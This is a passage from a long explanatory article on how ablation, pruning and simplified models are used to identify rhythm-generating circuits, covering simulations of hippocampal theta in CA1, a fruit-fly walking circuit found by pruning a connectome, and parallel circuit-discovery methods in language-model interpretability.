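| Ivy | 106 | 7.8 Hz | 1.1 |
| O-LM | 102 | 7.8 Hz | 1.0 |
| Schaffer collateral-associated | 98 | 9.8 Hz | 1.0 |
| Bistratified | 2.6 | 29.3 Hz | 3.4 |
| PV basket | 1.8 | 29.3 Hz | 3.8 |
| CCK basket | 1.1 | 3.9 Hz | 0.01 |
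| Neurogliaform | 1.0 | 13.7 Hz | 3.2 |
| Axo-axonic | 0.8 | 15.6 Hz | 3.8 |
| Pyramidal | below 0.001 | 70.3 Hz | below 0.001 |

Muting the ivy, O-LM or Schaffer collateral-associated interneurons changed theta power by at most 6%, while muting any of the other five interneuron types cut it to less than 3% of its original level.

Theta also depended on the connections between pyramidal cells, which are rare in CA1. Each pyramidal cell in the model contacts only 197 of the others. Removing just these connections eliminated theta as completely as muting the pyramidal cells did. Halving the number of connections cut theta power to 16% of its original level, and doubling it cut power to 22%.

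How closely a cell type follows the theta rhythm does not show whether the rhythm depends on it. Bezaire and colleagues scored how strongly each cell type's firing varied over the theta cycle. O-LM cells scored 0.76, tied with bistratified cells for the highest score, yet theta persisted without them. Neurogliaform and axo-axonic cells scored only 0.07, but muting either type almost eliminated theta.

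Experiments on isolated tissue support part of this picture. In 2015, Amilhon and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique for controlling chosen cells with light, in the isolated mouse hippocampus. According to Bezaire and colleagues, silencing the cells that contain parvalbumin markedly reduced theta, but silencing those that contain somatostatin, such as O-LM cells, did not. Similarly, in the simulation, halving the output of all the parvalbumin cells cut theta power to 6%, while halving the output of the somatostatin cells left it at 94%. The simulation did not predict the experiment, which came first, but the modellers had not tuned the connections within CA1 to match it.

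The model matches living tissue less well on firing rates. Its neurogliaform cells fired 55 times per second, compared with 6 in anaesthetised rats, and its CCK basket cells 54 times, compared with about 9. Silencing a cell type that fires too often in the model removes more inhibition than silencing the same cells in an animal would. When reviewers pointed out these discrepancies, Bezaire and colleagues replied that nobody yet knew how fast these cells fire in the isolated hippocampus, and that cells in a living brain probably receive extra inhibition from outside CA1.

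Pyramidal cells in the model also fired more than they typically do in animals. Electron microscope studies suggest that real pyramidal cells receive more inhibitory synapses than they did in the model. When the modellers scaled up inhibition to match, only 1% of the pyramidal cells were active, as in living animals. They ran the ablations without this correction because no one had identified where the extra inhibition comes from. So it's uncertain whether the same five types of interneuron would matter in the corrected network.

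### Lost, or moved to another frequency

Muting any one of five interneuron types nearly eliminated theta, but in four of these cases the network still had a strong rhythm. It oscillated at 13.7 Hz without neurogliaform cells, at 15.6 Hz without axo-axonic cells, and at 29.3 Hz when either PV basket cells or bistratified cells were muted separately. Each new peak was more than three times as powerful as the original theta peak. CCK basket cells were the only interneurons whose muting left the network without a strong rhythm at any frequency.

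For these four cell types, "theta lost" means that little power remained between 5 and 10 Hz. Someone who checked only whether the network still oscillated would have concluded that none of the four was necessary. The neurogliaform result, for example, is better evidence about why the network oscillates at 7.8 Hz than about why it oscillates at all.

The limits of the band also affect the results for different levels of input. When the input cells fired 1.4 times per second, power in the 5–10 Hz band fell to 38% of its original value, but the strongest peak had moved to 11.7 Hz and was 1.7 times as powerful as before. If we count frequencies up to 12 Hz as theta, the extra input strengthened theta. The published frequencies are about 2 Hz apart, so a single step from 9.8 to 11.7 Hz is enough to take the peak out of the band.

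At lower input the change was less orderly. At 0.5 spikes per second, the network lost its theta rhythm and instead oscillated at 19.5 Hz, with slightly more power than the original theta. At 0.2 spikes per second, the pyramidal cells did not fire at all.

A spectrum alone cannot show whether a new peak is the old rhythm at a new speed. The new peak at 29.3 Hz may be theta, sped up by muting the PV basket cells. But the intact network already had a weaker gamma rhythm at 25.4 Hz, so muting the cells may instead have abolished theta and let gamma grow. Bezaire and colleagues describe the change as a loss of theta that spared gamma. One way to check would be to mute the cells gradually. The theta peak would slide from 7.8 Hz towards 29.3 Hz if theta had sped up, or shrink while the gamma peak grew if gamma had replaced it.

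### Giving every interneuron the same electrical profile

Bezaire and colleagues also concluded that the diversity of interneurons is itself important for theta. They gave all eight types the electrical properties of a single type, but kept the differences in their connections. Theta disappeared with each of the four electrical profiles they tried.

The four failures differed, however. With the neurogliaform profile, the network oscillated at 39.1 Hz, with almost five times the power of the original theta. With the CCK basket profile, it oscillated at 62.5 Hz. With the PV basket or O-LM profile, the pyramidal cells near the simulated electrode never fired, so there was no spiking to analyze for a rhythm.

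The researchers then converted the interneurons step by step into complete PV basket cells, and theta did not appear at any stage. They tested the fully converted network at eight levels of input, from 0.01 to 1.2 spikes per second, and the pyramidal cells fired at only one level, very weakly. Adding random variation between the cells did not restore theta.

This is weak evidence that theta needs diversity itself. Making all the interneurons alike also changes the total amount of inhibition, and a network with silent pyramidal cells cannot produce theta however diverse its interneurons are. A better test would adjust the strength of inhibition after each conversion until the pyramidal cells fired at their original rate. Bezaire and colleagues acknowledge that theta might exist under some untested settings, though they expect a smaller range of such settings than in the intact network.

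### Slow inhibition and its total charge

One of their experiments tested why theta depends on neurogliaform cells. Theta did not depend on ivy cells, which was puzzling because the two types are closely related and the model has more ivy cells. The main difference is that ivy cells act only on GABA-A receptors, which produce brief inhibition, while neurogliaform cells also act on GABA-B receptors, which produce much longer-lasting inhibition. When the researchers removed only the GABA-B inhibition, theta power fell sharply.

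Theta could have disappeared because slow inhibition sets its pace, or because slow inhibition lasts longer and so moves more total electric charge across the membrane. To separate these possibilities, Bezaire and colleagues left out the slow part of the inhibition and strengthened the fast part until it carried about the same charge. Theta returned, so the rhythm needed the amount of inhibition that neurogliaform cells supplied, but not its slow timing.

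Matching the charge required fast synapses almost 300 times as strong as normal, which is biologically unrealistic. This does not undermine the conclusion about timing, because the experiment tested whether theta could exist without slow inhibition, and it could. Real neurogliaform cells probably need slow receptors, because they have no other way to deliver so much charge. The experiment also does not show what the charge does. It might keep the pyramidal cells from firing too early in each cycle, or it might restrain other interneurons, since neurogliaform cells also inhibit one another.

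### Factors without a mechanism

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments alongside the paper. The reviewers, including Frances Skinner, who later studied how theta's frequency is controlled, praised the model but wrote that the paper identified factors, such as diversity, and "not really a generation mechanism". In their view, listing the parts theta depends on did not explain how those parts produce it.

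In response, Bezaire and colleagues added a hypothesis about the cycle. They propose an excitatory–inhibitory loop in which the pyramidal cells mainly drive the PV basket and bistratified cells. As the inhibition wears off, the pyramidal cells' firing builds up gradually, probably because the first cells to fire excite others.

This hypothesis gives a role to several of the parts that the ablations identified, but not to the CCK basket, axo-axonic or neurogliaform cells, though theta nearly vanished when any one of them was switched off. It also does not explain the frequency. A cycle at 7.8 Hz lasts about 128 ms, and according to the paper, the pyramidal cells are silent for only about a sixth of it, or 21 ms. The build-up takes up most of the remaining time, and the hypothesis does not explain why it should last about 100 ms rather than 30. Later researchers have studied that question with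 smaller models of the same rhythm.

### When several mechanisms produce the same rhythm

Ablation can also miss a part that generates the rhythm. Modellers had proposed several mechanisms for theta, but theta continued when experimenters inactivated them one at a time. Hummos and Nair (2015) started from this conflict in *Multiple mechanisms of theta rhythm generation in a model of the hippocampus*.

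Their own model included a network of CA3 cells, and they found four mechanisms in it that could generate theta. Single pyramidal cells respond most strongly to input at theta frequencies. Pyramidal cells excite one another. O-LM cells and pyramidal cells form a loop. Finally, input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex is correlated across cells. Inactivating any one of the four did not disrupt the rhythm, because the others sustained it.

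This changes how we should read the negative results from CA1. When Bezaire and colleagues muted the O-LM cells in their model, theta survived, so it did not depend on those cells while everything else was working. But O-LM cells may still contribute to theta, or be able to sustain it if another part failed. To find out, researchers would have to mute cell types in combination. Simulating all 256 combinations of the eight interneuron types, at four hours each on 3,000 processors, would take about 43 days with the input held fixed.

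Positive results also call for caution. Theta in Hummos and Nair's model depended on the overall level of excitation, so they warn that any manipulation that changes excitation may strengthen or weaken theta without acting on its mechanism. Muting an interneuron type is such a manipulation, since it removes inhibition from the whole network. Bos and colleagues avoided this problem in their cortex model by replacing the connections they removed with random spikes. Bezaire and colleagues made a comparable correction only for the neurogliaform cells.

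### A second full-scale model

If the ablations identified what CA1 needs for theta, another detailed CA1 model with the same parts should produce it too. Romani, Antonietti and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Community-based Reconstruction and Simulation of a Full-scale Model of Region CA1*. It has 456,380 cells and follows the region's curved shape, whereas Bezaire and colleagues used a simple block. The published version of the paper, *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model*, reports three attempts to obtain theta without rhythmic input.

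In one attempt, the only excitation came from the small spontaneous signals that synapses release without a spike, which produced irregular activity over a wide range of frequencies. In another, the researchers supplied random spikes from CA3 and adjusted their rate until the pyramidal cells fired as often as those in Bezaire and colleagues' model. This produced an irregular rhythm in the beta band, which lies between theta and gamma. In the third, they made all the cells more excitable, which produced an intermittent rhythm at 10–12 Hz. They counted this as theta because their theta band extended to 12 Hz, but most of it would have fallen outside the 5–10 Hz band of the earlier study. They found no way to make the model generate regular theta by itself.

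When the input from CA3 rose and fell eight times per second, the simulated CA1 oscillated at 8 Hz, but all its cell types fired at nearly the same point in the cycle, unlike those of living animals. Romani and colleagues also imitated the medial septum by rhythmically inhibiting the parvalbumin cells. This produced strong, regular theta, and different cell types fired at different points in the cycle, which is closer to what experimenters observe. In both cases, however, the researchers supplied the frequency themselves. The results show that CA1 can pass on a theta rhythm from elsewhere, but they do not explain how the isolated hippocampus generates its own.

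Given random input, the CA1 model by Bezaire and colleagues generates theta, while the newer model produces a faster rhythm. The ablations suggest a possible reason. The newer model has no neurogliaform cells and no GABA-B receptors, and when Bezaire and colleagues muted the neurogliaform cells in their model, theta gave way to a rhythm at 13.7 Hz, just above the theta band. This fits the idea that neurogliaform cells are needed for theta, but it is far from proof, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, only the newer one includes synapses that weaken or strengthen with use. Adding neurogliaform cells to the newer model would test the idea directly.

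### Ablation in language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability face similar problems when they ablate parts of a language model. Most language models process text through a series of layers, with later layers working on the output of earlier ones. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who found that when they ablated attention heads, later components partly compensated for the loss. The amount of this self-repair varied between inputs. Suppose a head adds 4 points to the score of the correct next word, and later components add 3 extra points when the head is missing. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 1 point, so it looks less important than a head that contributes 2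 points and has no backup.

Self-repair resembles the redundancy in Hummos and Nair's model, but in a language model only later parts of the computation can compensate. In a brain circuit, compensation can come from anywhere because the connections form loops. Even the cells that send input to the muted ones can compensate.

The choice of measurement matters as much here as it did for theta. Hu and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Zhang and Nanda, on activation patching, which replaces a part's value with its value from a different input. The results can change with how researchers alter the input and which score they use. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 90% and the next-best word 5%, and an ablation changes these to 50% and 30%. Accuracy is unchanged because the correct word is still the most probable, but the model's confidence in it has fallen sharply. A report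 that a head "does not matter" therefore needs to include the score used, just as a report that theta was lost needs to include the frequency band.

The effect of an ablation can also depend on when it is measured. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finch experiments in which suddenly silencing one song region disrupted singing at once, while permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. Apparently the sudden loss disturbed downstream circuits, which later recovered. The ablations in the theta simulations resemble the sudden silencing. Each simulation covered only a few seconds, and its synapses could not adapt, so it could not have shown such a recovery.

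### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal role from its causal relevance. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Ablation is good evidence of relevance, at least under the conditions tested, but the same result may fit several accounts of the part's role. To choose between these accounts, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the part is supposed to perform, then working out where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

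The neurogliaform experiment comes close to this. Muting the cells showed that they were relevant, but further muting could not have shown that they don't set the pace of theta. Replacing slow inhibition with fast inhibition did show this, because the replacement worked, and it would have failed at any strength if the cells set the pace.

A similar experiment could test whether PV basket cells and axo-axonic cells play different roles in theta. Muting either type cut theta power to less than 2% of its original level and left a faster rhythm of about the same strength. But PV basket cells fire mostly just after the pyramidal cells, perhaps ending each burst of activity, while axo-axonic cells fire at a nearly constant rate. Researchers could mute each type and replace its output with steady inhibition of the same average strength. Theta should return when the axo-axonic cells are replaced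 if they only hold down the overall level of excitation, but not when the PV basket cells are replaced if they time the cycle.

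## Pruning a simulated nerve cord to a minimal circuit

Muting one cell type at a time shows what a rhythm depends on while the rest of the network is working, but not how few cells could produce the rhythm. To find that out, modellers can prune the network by removing cells, and leaving them out, until removing any more would stop the rhythm. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues pruned a simulation of a fruit fly's nerve cord. They posted a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in October 2026.

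The researchers were looking for a central pattern generator (CPG), a circuit that turns steady input into rhythmic output. CPGs drive breathing, swimming and walking in many animals. Some contain cells that burst rhythmically on their own, while in others, such as the swimming circuit of the sea slug *Tritonia*, no cell does this and the rhythm comes from the network. Before this work, nobody had identified the walking circuit in any animal. Textbooks just draw a circle and write "CPG" in it, John Tuthill, one of the study's senior researchers, told The Transmitter in *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026).

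### A model built from a wiring diagram

A fly's ventral nerve cord is the counterpart of a spinal cord. Researchers have used electron microscope images to map the neurons and synapses of one male and one female cord. Such a map is called a connectome. The preprint's main model uses the part of the male connectome that controls the front legs, which has 4,604 neurons and about 3.8 million synapses. These include 1,318 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain, and 144 motor neurons, which drive the leg muscles. The other 3,142 are premotor neurons, which connect to the motor neurons and to one another.

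The model tracks each neuron's firing rate r with the equation

τᵢrᵢ′ = −rᵢ + fᵢ(Iᵢ + bΣⱼwᵢⱼrⱼ)

Here Iᵢ is any outside input to neuron i, b is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. The function fᵢ is zero until the input passes the neuron's threshold. It then rises with a slope called the gain and levels off at a maximum rate.

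The connectome supplies the synapse counts, but not each neuron's threshold, gain, maximum rate or time constant τ. That leaves 18,416 unknown parameters. The researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges, with time constants averaging 20 ms, and repeated every simulation with many draws. They also made large neurons less excitable than small ones, a step they describe as critical to their results. No neuron in the model can oscillate by itself.

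The review *Connectomes* points out that simulations of this kind infer whether a neuron is excitatory or inhibitory from its predicted neurotransmitter, so errors in the prediction carry over into the dynamics. They also estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, although the true relationship is probably not linear.

### Most descending neurons produced no rhythm

Pugliese and colleagues stimulated each of the 933 excitatory descending neurons with steady input and scored how rhythmically the motor neurons fired. They compared each motor neuron's activity with a copy of itself shifted in time. If the activity repeats, the two match whenever the shift equals a whole number of periods. They divided the strength of this match by that of a sine wave of the same frequency, then averaged the results over all active motor neurons. A score of 0 means no rhythm and 1 means a perfectly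 regular one.

Each neuron got 16 one-second simulations, with the input adjusted until between 5 and 500 neurons were active. For 184 of the descending neurons, no simulation met this condition. Another 455 scored zero, and only 37 averaged more than 0.5. The left and right neurons of a type called DNg100 scored highest, both at about 0.98. Earlier experiments had shown that stimulating DNg100 makes flies walk, even without their heads. The four neurons of another type, DNb08, scored between 0.80 and 0.96, and nobody had yet studied what they do.

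A low score is weak evidence that a neuron does not drive walking. The two neurons of type DNg97 scored 0.04 and 0.26, and the four MDN neurons scored between 0 and 0.43. But The Transmitter reports that experimenters have since made headless flies walk by stimulating either type. The screen may have missed them because it activated one neuron at a time, or because the simulated legs send no sensory signals back.

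The rhythm that DNg100 produced was more robust. It appeared reliably in 1,024 simulations of each connectome with varied cell properties. It also survived when the researchers added random errors of up to 10% to the connection strengths, close to the estimated uncertainty in the synapse counts. With larger errors, fewer motor neurons responded and the simulations became unstable. Pugliese and colleagues conclude that the rhythm depends on the general structure of the wiring rather than exact synapse counts. The evidence supports this for small errors, but with little margin beyond the estimated uncertainty, and the added errors never turned an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one.

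The motor neurons oscillated at roughly the stepping frequency of real flies (7 to 15 Hz). This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's frequency is inversely proportional to the assumed time constant. With an average time constant of 10 ms, also within the range the researchers tried, the rhythm would be about twice as fast.

### How the pruning works

DNg100 connects to more than 1,400 cells in the nerve cord, and these are densely connected to one another, so tracing paths from DNg100 to the motor neurons would not reveal which cells generate the rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues pruned the network instead:

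1. Draw the properties of all the cells at random and keep them fixed for the whole run.
2. Simulate one second of activity with steady input to DNg100, and remove every neuron that stays silent.
3. Pick one of the remaining neurons at random, with quieter neurons more likely to be picked, and silence it.
4. Simulate again. If the rhythmicity score is still at least 0.5, leave the neuron out for good, along with any others that have fallen silent. If the score is lower, put the neuron back.
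5. Repeat until no remaining neuron can go without the score falling below 0.5.

The procedure never removes motor neurons, because the score depends on them. When it finishes, every remaining interneuron is necessary to the reduced network, so the result meets the usual definition of a minimal circuit. It may not be the smallest circuit that could oscillate, because each run follows only one path through the possible removals, and the 3,142 premotor neurons could form about five billion groups of three.

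In the male network, 636 of 1,024 runs ended with the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). Another 102 runs ended with E1, E2 and a different inhibitory cell, I2. A further 123 ended with a larger circuit that contained E1 and E2 but neither I1 nor I2. In the female network, most runs ended with four neurons, and I2 usually took the place of I1.

| Stimulated neuron and connectome | Most common minimal circuit | Share of runs | Rhythm in the full network lost or badly degraded without | Rhythm in the full network survived without |
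|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNg100, male | E1, E2, I1 | 62.1% | E1 or E2 | I1 |
| DNg100, female | E1, E2, E3, I2 | 70.4% | E1 or E2 | E3 or I2 |
| DNb08, male | E1, E2, E4, E5, I2 | 45.4% | E1, E2, E4 or E5 | I2 |

The share of runs that produce a circuit is not the probability that it is the right one. If any of several inhibitory cells would work, which one survives depends partly on the order of removal, and this procedure tends to remove quiet cells first. Cell properties and the order of removal both varied between runs. To find out which of the two leads to different circuits, the researchers could prune the same network many times with the cell properties fixed.

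E2's appearance in both connectomes also depends on a judgement about its sign. The researchers inferred the sign of each neuron in the female connectome from its developmental lineage, which would have made E2 and three other neurons inhibitory. They made all four excitatory instead, because the software that predicts neurotransmitters for the male connectome had classified the same cells as excitatory with a probability above 0.81. This was reasonable, but if the prediction is wrong for E2, then E2 has the wrong sign in both networks.

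### How three neurons oscillate

DNg100 makes 187 synapses onto E1 and none onto E2 or I1. E1 makes 539 synapses onto E2, and E2 makes 71 onto I1. I1 makes 531 synapses back onto E1 and 172 onto E2.

Steady input from DNg100 makes E1 fire. E1 excites E2, and E2 then excites I1, which inhibits both excitatory cells until its excitatory input fades. This is an excitatory–inhibitory loop with one extra stage. The circuit still oscillated when Pugliese and colleagues deleted every connection among the three cells except E1 to E2, E2 to I1 and I1 to E1. It also oscillated when they replaced the firing-rate equations with a model of spiking neurons.

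The extra stage matters because of timing. If all the cells in the ring have the same time constant τ, each cell's activity lags behind its input at angular frequency ω by an angle whose tangent is ωτ. To sustain itself, a disturbance must return to its starting point in phase. The inhibitory connection inverts the disturbance, which shifts it by half a cycle, so the lags of the three cells must make up the other half. Each lag is then 60°, which gives ωτ = √3. With τ = 20 ms, the frequency is 13.8 Hz, close to the 14.1 Hz that Pugliese and colleagues calculated from a linearised version of their circuit. At this frequency each cell halves the size of the disturbance, so the three connections together must amplify it eightfold to keep it going.

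With only two cells in the loop, each would have to lag by 90°, which no cell does at any finite frequency. A loop of one excitatory and one inhibitory cell can therefore oscillate only if the excitatory cell also excites itself, as the excitatory population does in the Wilson–Cowan model. But single neurons in the fly rarely form synapses onto themselves.

Mutual excitation appears to be optional, although Pugliese and colleagues argue that the circuit needs at least two excitatory cells that excite each other. Their ring still oscillated without the connection from E2 to E1, which has only 19 synapses anyway. The second excitatory cell seems to matter because it adds delay and amplification, as they also suggest.

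### Sufficient alone, necessary in the whole network

Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient to produce the rhythm, but not whether the full network needs each of its cells. To test that, Pugliese and colleagues also silenced the cells one at a time in the full simulations. Silencing E1 or E2 abolished the rhythm. The rhythm continued without I1, even though the three-neuron circuit needs it, because other inhibitory cells with similar connections compensated.

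The simulations with DNb08 show a mismatch in the other direction. Silencing E1 in the full network badly degraded the rhythm, yet 129 of the 1,024 pruning runs ended with a five-neuron circuit that did not include E1. Perhaps the network could do without E1 only after pruning had removed other cells, such as ones that inhibited the remaining neurons. Or perhaps, with the cell properties in those runs, even the full network did not need E1. Either way, a sufficient circuit can lack a cell that the full network normally needs.

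A sufficient circuit is also only guaranteed to reproduce what the pruning criterion measured. The rhythmicity score doesn't measure frequency, how frequency responds to input, or how many motor neurons are active. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the rhythm faster in the full network but didn't change its frequency in the three-neuron circuit. The small circuit therefore explains why there is a rhythm, but not how the fly could speed it up. Pugliese and colleagues suggest that extended versions of the screen could find larger circuits that also preserve the frequency's response to stimulation. The screen would have to simulate several input strengths at each step and reject any removal that flattened this response.

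Silencing removed cells also favours circuits that can oscillate without the background activity of an intact nerve cord. In the fly model, removed cells contribute nothing, whereas Bos and colleagues replaced the connections they removed with random spikes. By the end of a run, E1 has lost nearly all of its usual input apart from that of DNg100. Pruning could therefore discard cells that generate the rhythm only when background activity is present.

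### Tests in living flies

Pugliese and colleagues used optogenetics to test two of the full model's predictions in flies. The flies were headless, so that commands from the brain could not interfere.

Seven flies stood on an air-supported ball while a laser activated their DNg100 neurons at three intensities. As the model predicted, the flies stepped faster at medium than at low intensity (p = 0.032). The difference between low and high intensity was also statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the difference between medium and high was not (p = 0.352). This small sample gives modest support to the full network only, since the three-neuron circuit does not speed up with stronger input.

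The test of DNb08 was more demanding because nobody knew what those neurons did. In ten flies, activating them produced rhythmic movements of the front legs (p = 0.036) and middle legs (p = 0.004). The movements resembled the searching or flailing of insets that have lost their footing, and they were more reliable when the experimenters removed the ball. The simulation had correctly predicted that the legs would move rhythmically, but not the kind of movement.

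Neither experiment tested E1, E2 or I1. The model predicts that silencing E1 or E2 in a living fly would stop the leg rhythm that DNg100 drives, but testing this requires new genetic lines that target those cells. Recordings could also show whether the real neurons burst on their own, in which case the rhythm would not come from the network alone.

### A second circuit, found without pruning

In *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, Sapkal, Bidaye and colleagues (2026) used behavioural experiments to try to separate the rhythm that the nerve cord produces from the rhythmic signals that moving legs send back to it. According to The Transmitter, they stimulated descending neurons in headless flies that stood on a normal or slippery surface, hung in the air, or had lost the lower halves of their legs. Stimulating DNg100, DNg97 or MDN drove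 walking movements in every condition, and flies with amputated legs moved the stumps. Sapkal and colleagues conclude that each leg has its own pattern generator, whose natural period appears when sensory feedback is reduced.

They then searched the connectome for cells on which the descending neurons for forward walking, backward walking and stopping converge. They found a network of five neurons, repeated for every leg and connected directly to the motor neurons. Only one of the five belongs to the three-neuron circuit of Pugliese and colleagues, and two belong to the five-neuron circuit for DNb08. Bidaye called this agreement encouraging. It suggests that both groups are looking in the right part of the nerve cord, but they have not identified the same circuit.

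The two methods miss different things. The simulation leaves out feedback from the legs, and it failed to coordinate the left and right legs. Many muscles that should take part in walking, including the main ones that flex the lower leg, stayed silent or did not move rhythmically. The network that Sapkal and colleagues found sends signals to cells that inhibit the matching circuit on the opposite side, which might be how the legs alternate. But the neurobiologist Ronald Calabrese told The Transmitter that their search could have missed parts of the circuit because it followed only direct connections from descending neurons. DNg100, for example, has no direct connection to E2 or I1. Tracing connections also cannot show that a set of cells will oscillate, which the simulation can at least check.

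A different mechanism may operate in the same nerve cord. In the traditional half-centre model of walking, two groups of cells inhibit each other and take turns being active. The neuroscientist Rune Berg was surprised that the three-neuron circuit lacks this arrangement. However, *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* models how a family of neurons called 13A, which inhibit one another, could produce rhythmic leg movements or help to shape a rhythm from elsewhere. One 13A neuron belongs to the five-cell circuit that 123 of the male pruning runs reached, so the pruning results do not rule out a role for these cells.

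### Automated circuit discovery in language models

Interpretability researchers prune artificial networks for much the same reason. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced a procedure called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC treats a language model as a graph of connected components, such as attention heads. Starting from the output, it replaces the value each connection normally carries with the value from an altered input, then measures how far the model's predictions shift. If they shift by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the connection. The researchers tested ACDC on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, using sentences that require a year later than one already mentioned. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

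ACDC removes connections and substitutes values from another input, whereas Pugliese and colleagues remove whole cells and substitute nothing. But both procedures test one part at a time and never reconsider a part once it is gone, so both handle redundancy badly. Suppose an output is on whenever part A or part B is on. Whichever part is tested first is removed, because the other keeps the output on, and the other then has to stay. Each run therefore finds only one of the two parts. Ablating each part while leaving the other intact would find neither, since the output stays on both times. In the fly model, ablation alone would have suggested that the rhythm needs no particular inhibitory cell, and a single pruning run would have suggested that it needs I1. Together, the two methods show that it needs strong inhibition, which any of several cells can supply.

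Later methods assess all the connections at once instead of testing each in turn. Attribution methods estimate the connections' effects from the network's gradients, and mask optimisation learns which set of connections to keep. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compared such methods on several models and tasks, and these two kinds located circuits best. It scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary threshold like the 0.5 in the fly study. But a high score for reproducing the model's behaviour would not show whether another circuit could reproduce it equally well.

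In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, then pruned them separately for each of a set of simple tasks. A circuit had to perform its task when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. They also checked that the rest of the model did badly at the task when they fixed the circuit's own parts this way. This second check tests whether the model needs the circuit as a whole, whereas silencing I1 alone in the fly model tests whether the network needs one particular member of the circuit.

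### Several circuits that pass the same test

If different pruning runs find different circuits, the search procedure might be at fault. Maxime Méloux and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by training networks small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. The networks computed logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output perfectly. A single circuit could also have many interpretations, because logical operations could be assigned to its units in many ways that matched their activity. The researchers also started from a candidate algorithm and looked for a place in the network that carried it out. Several algorithms passed this test in the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

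These networks were far smaller than a language model or a nerve cord, so the number of alternative explanations in a larger system could be quite different. But the results show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique, even after a perfect search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Maxime Peyrard and François Portet found a related problem in practice. The circuits that a widely used attribution method identified varied considerably when they resampled the data, and also depended on the method's settings. The 1,024 repetitions in the fly study are therefore a strength, since a single run could have given any of the circuits on the list.

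Even a single circuit can have several interpretations. Researchers could agree that E1, E2 and I1 generate the fly circuit's rhythm and still disagree about whether the two excitatory cells matter because they excite each other or because they add a delay. Pruning more cells would not settle this, because both explanations require all three. Deleting the connection from E2 to E1 did distinguish between them, at least in the isolated circuit.

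It is harder to establish whether the intact nerve cord uses this circuit. In the simulation, modellers could test this for I1, which shares its role with other cells, by holding the output of every other inhibitory cell at its usual average and letting only I1's output vary over the cycle. If the rhythm continued at its normal frequency, I1 could supply the timing under nearly normal conditions. They could then hold I1's output steady and let the others vary. If the rhythm continued again, the full network would have more than one working source of rhythmic inhibition, and no minimal circuit with a single inhibitory cell would describe it completely.

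## Replacing a detailed model with a simpler one

Ablation and pruning remove parts of a system but leave the remaining parts as complicated as before. Modellers can instead build a reduced model, with simpler cells and fewer cell types, and use it to explain the detailed one. Frances Skinner and her co-workers in Toronto have used this approach to study hippocampal theta for about ten years. Their work is a useful test of the approach because reviewers publicly disputed many of the steps.

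### Theta from two kinds of cell

In *Combining Theory, Model, and Experiment* (2017), Katie Ferguson, Alexandra Chatzikalymniou and Skinner modelled about one cubic millimetre of CA1, which they estimated to be enough tissue to generate theta on its own. Their network has 10,000 excitatory pyramidal cells and 500 inhibitory cells that contain parvalbumin (PV cells). They fitted both cell types to recordings from the isolated hippocampus and left out all other interneurons.

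Each model cell has only two variables, its voltage V and a slow current u that opposes firing. Between spikes, u follows the equation

u′ = a[b(V − v) − u]

where v is the resting voltage. Each spike also adds a fixed amount, d, to u. For the pyramidal cells, a is 0.0012 per millisecond, b is 3 nanosiemens and d is 10 picoamperes (pA). These numbers give the cells the two properties on which the explanation rests.

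In spike-frequency adaptation, a cell under steady input fires more and more slowly. Each spike raises the opposing current, u, by 10 pA, and near the resting voltage only about 11% of that increase decays in the next 100 ms, so u builds up.

The other is post-inhibitory rebound, the tendency to fire when inhibition ends. While inhibition holds V below rest, b(V − v) is negative, so u falls below zero and starts to promote firing. If V stays 2 mV below rest for long enough, u settles at −6 pA. When the inhibition stops, this acts like 6 pA of excitation, more than the roughly 4 pA the cell needs to fire.

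When given some steady excitation, the pyramidal cells produced a theta rhythm without any inhibitory cells. They excited one another into a burst, and adaptation then quietened them until the next burst. However, more than half of them took part in each burst, whereas probably 20% or fewer do in the isolated hippocampus.

Adding the PV cells solved this problem. In one network, only about 550 of the 10,000 pyramidal cells fired per burst. The burst excites the PV cells, which then silence the pyramidal cells. Adaptation holds back the cells that have just fired, and the inhibition prepares others to rebound. As the inhibition wears off, some of these other cells fire and start the next burst. In another example, adding the PV cells raised the frequency from 3.1 to 6.7 Hz, although the outside excitation stayed the same. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the increase to rebound.

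The researchers ran nearly 6,000 simulations with different connections and inputs, and found two regimes that produced theta. Measurements from the isolated hippocampus showed that during theta, PV cells receive up to about 1,000 pA of excitation and 200 pA of inhibition, while pyramidal cells receive less than 20 pA of excitation and about 200 pA of inhibition. Both regimes could match the balance in pyramidal cells, but only one also matched the balance in PV cells. In that regime, a PV cell had to be more likely to connect to a given pyramidal cell than the reverse, which gave the researchers a prediction to check against anatomy.

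### Varying the pyramidal cells

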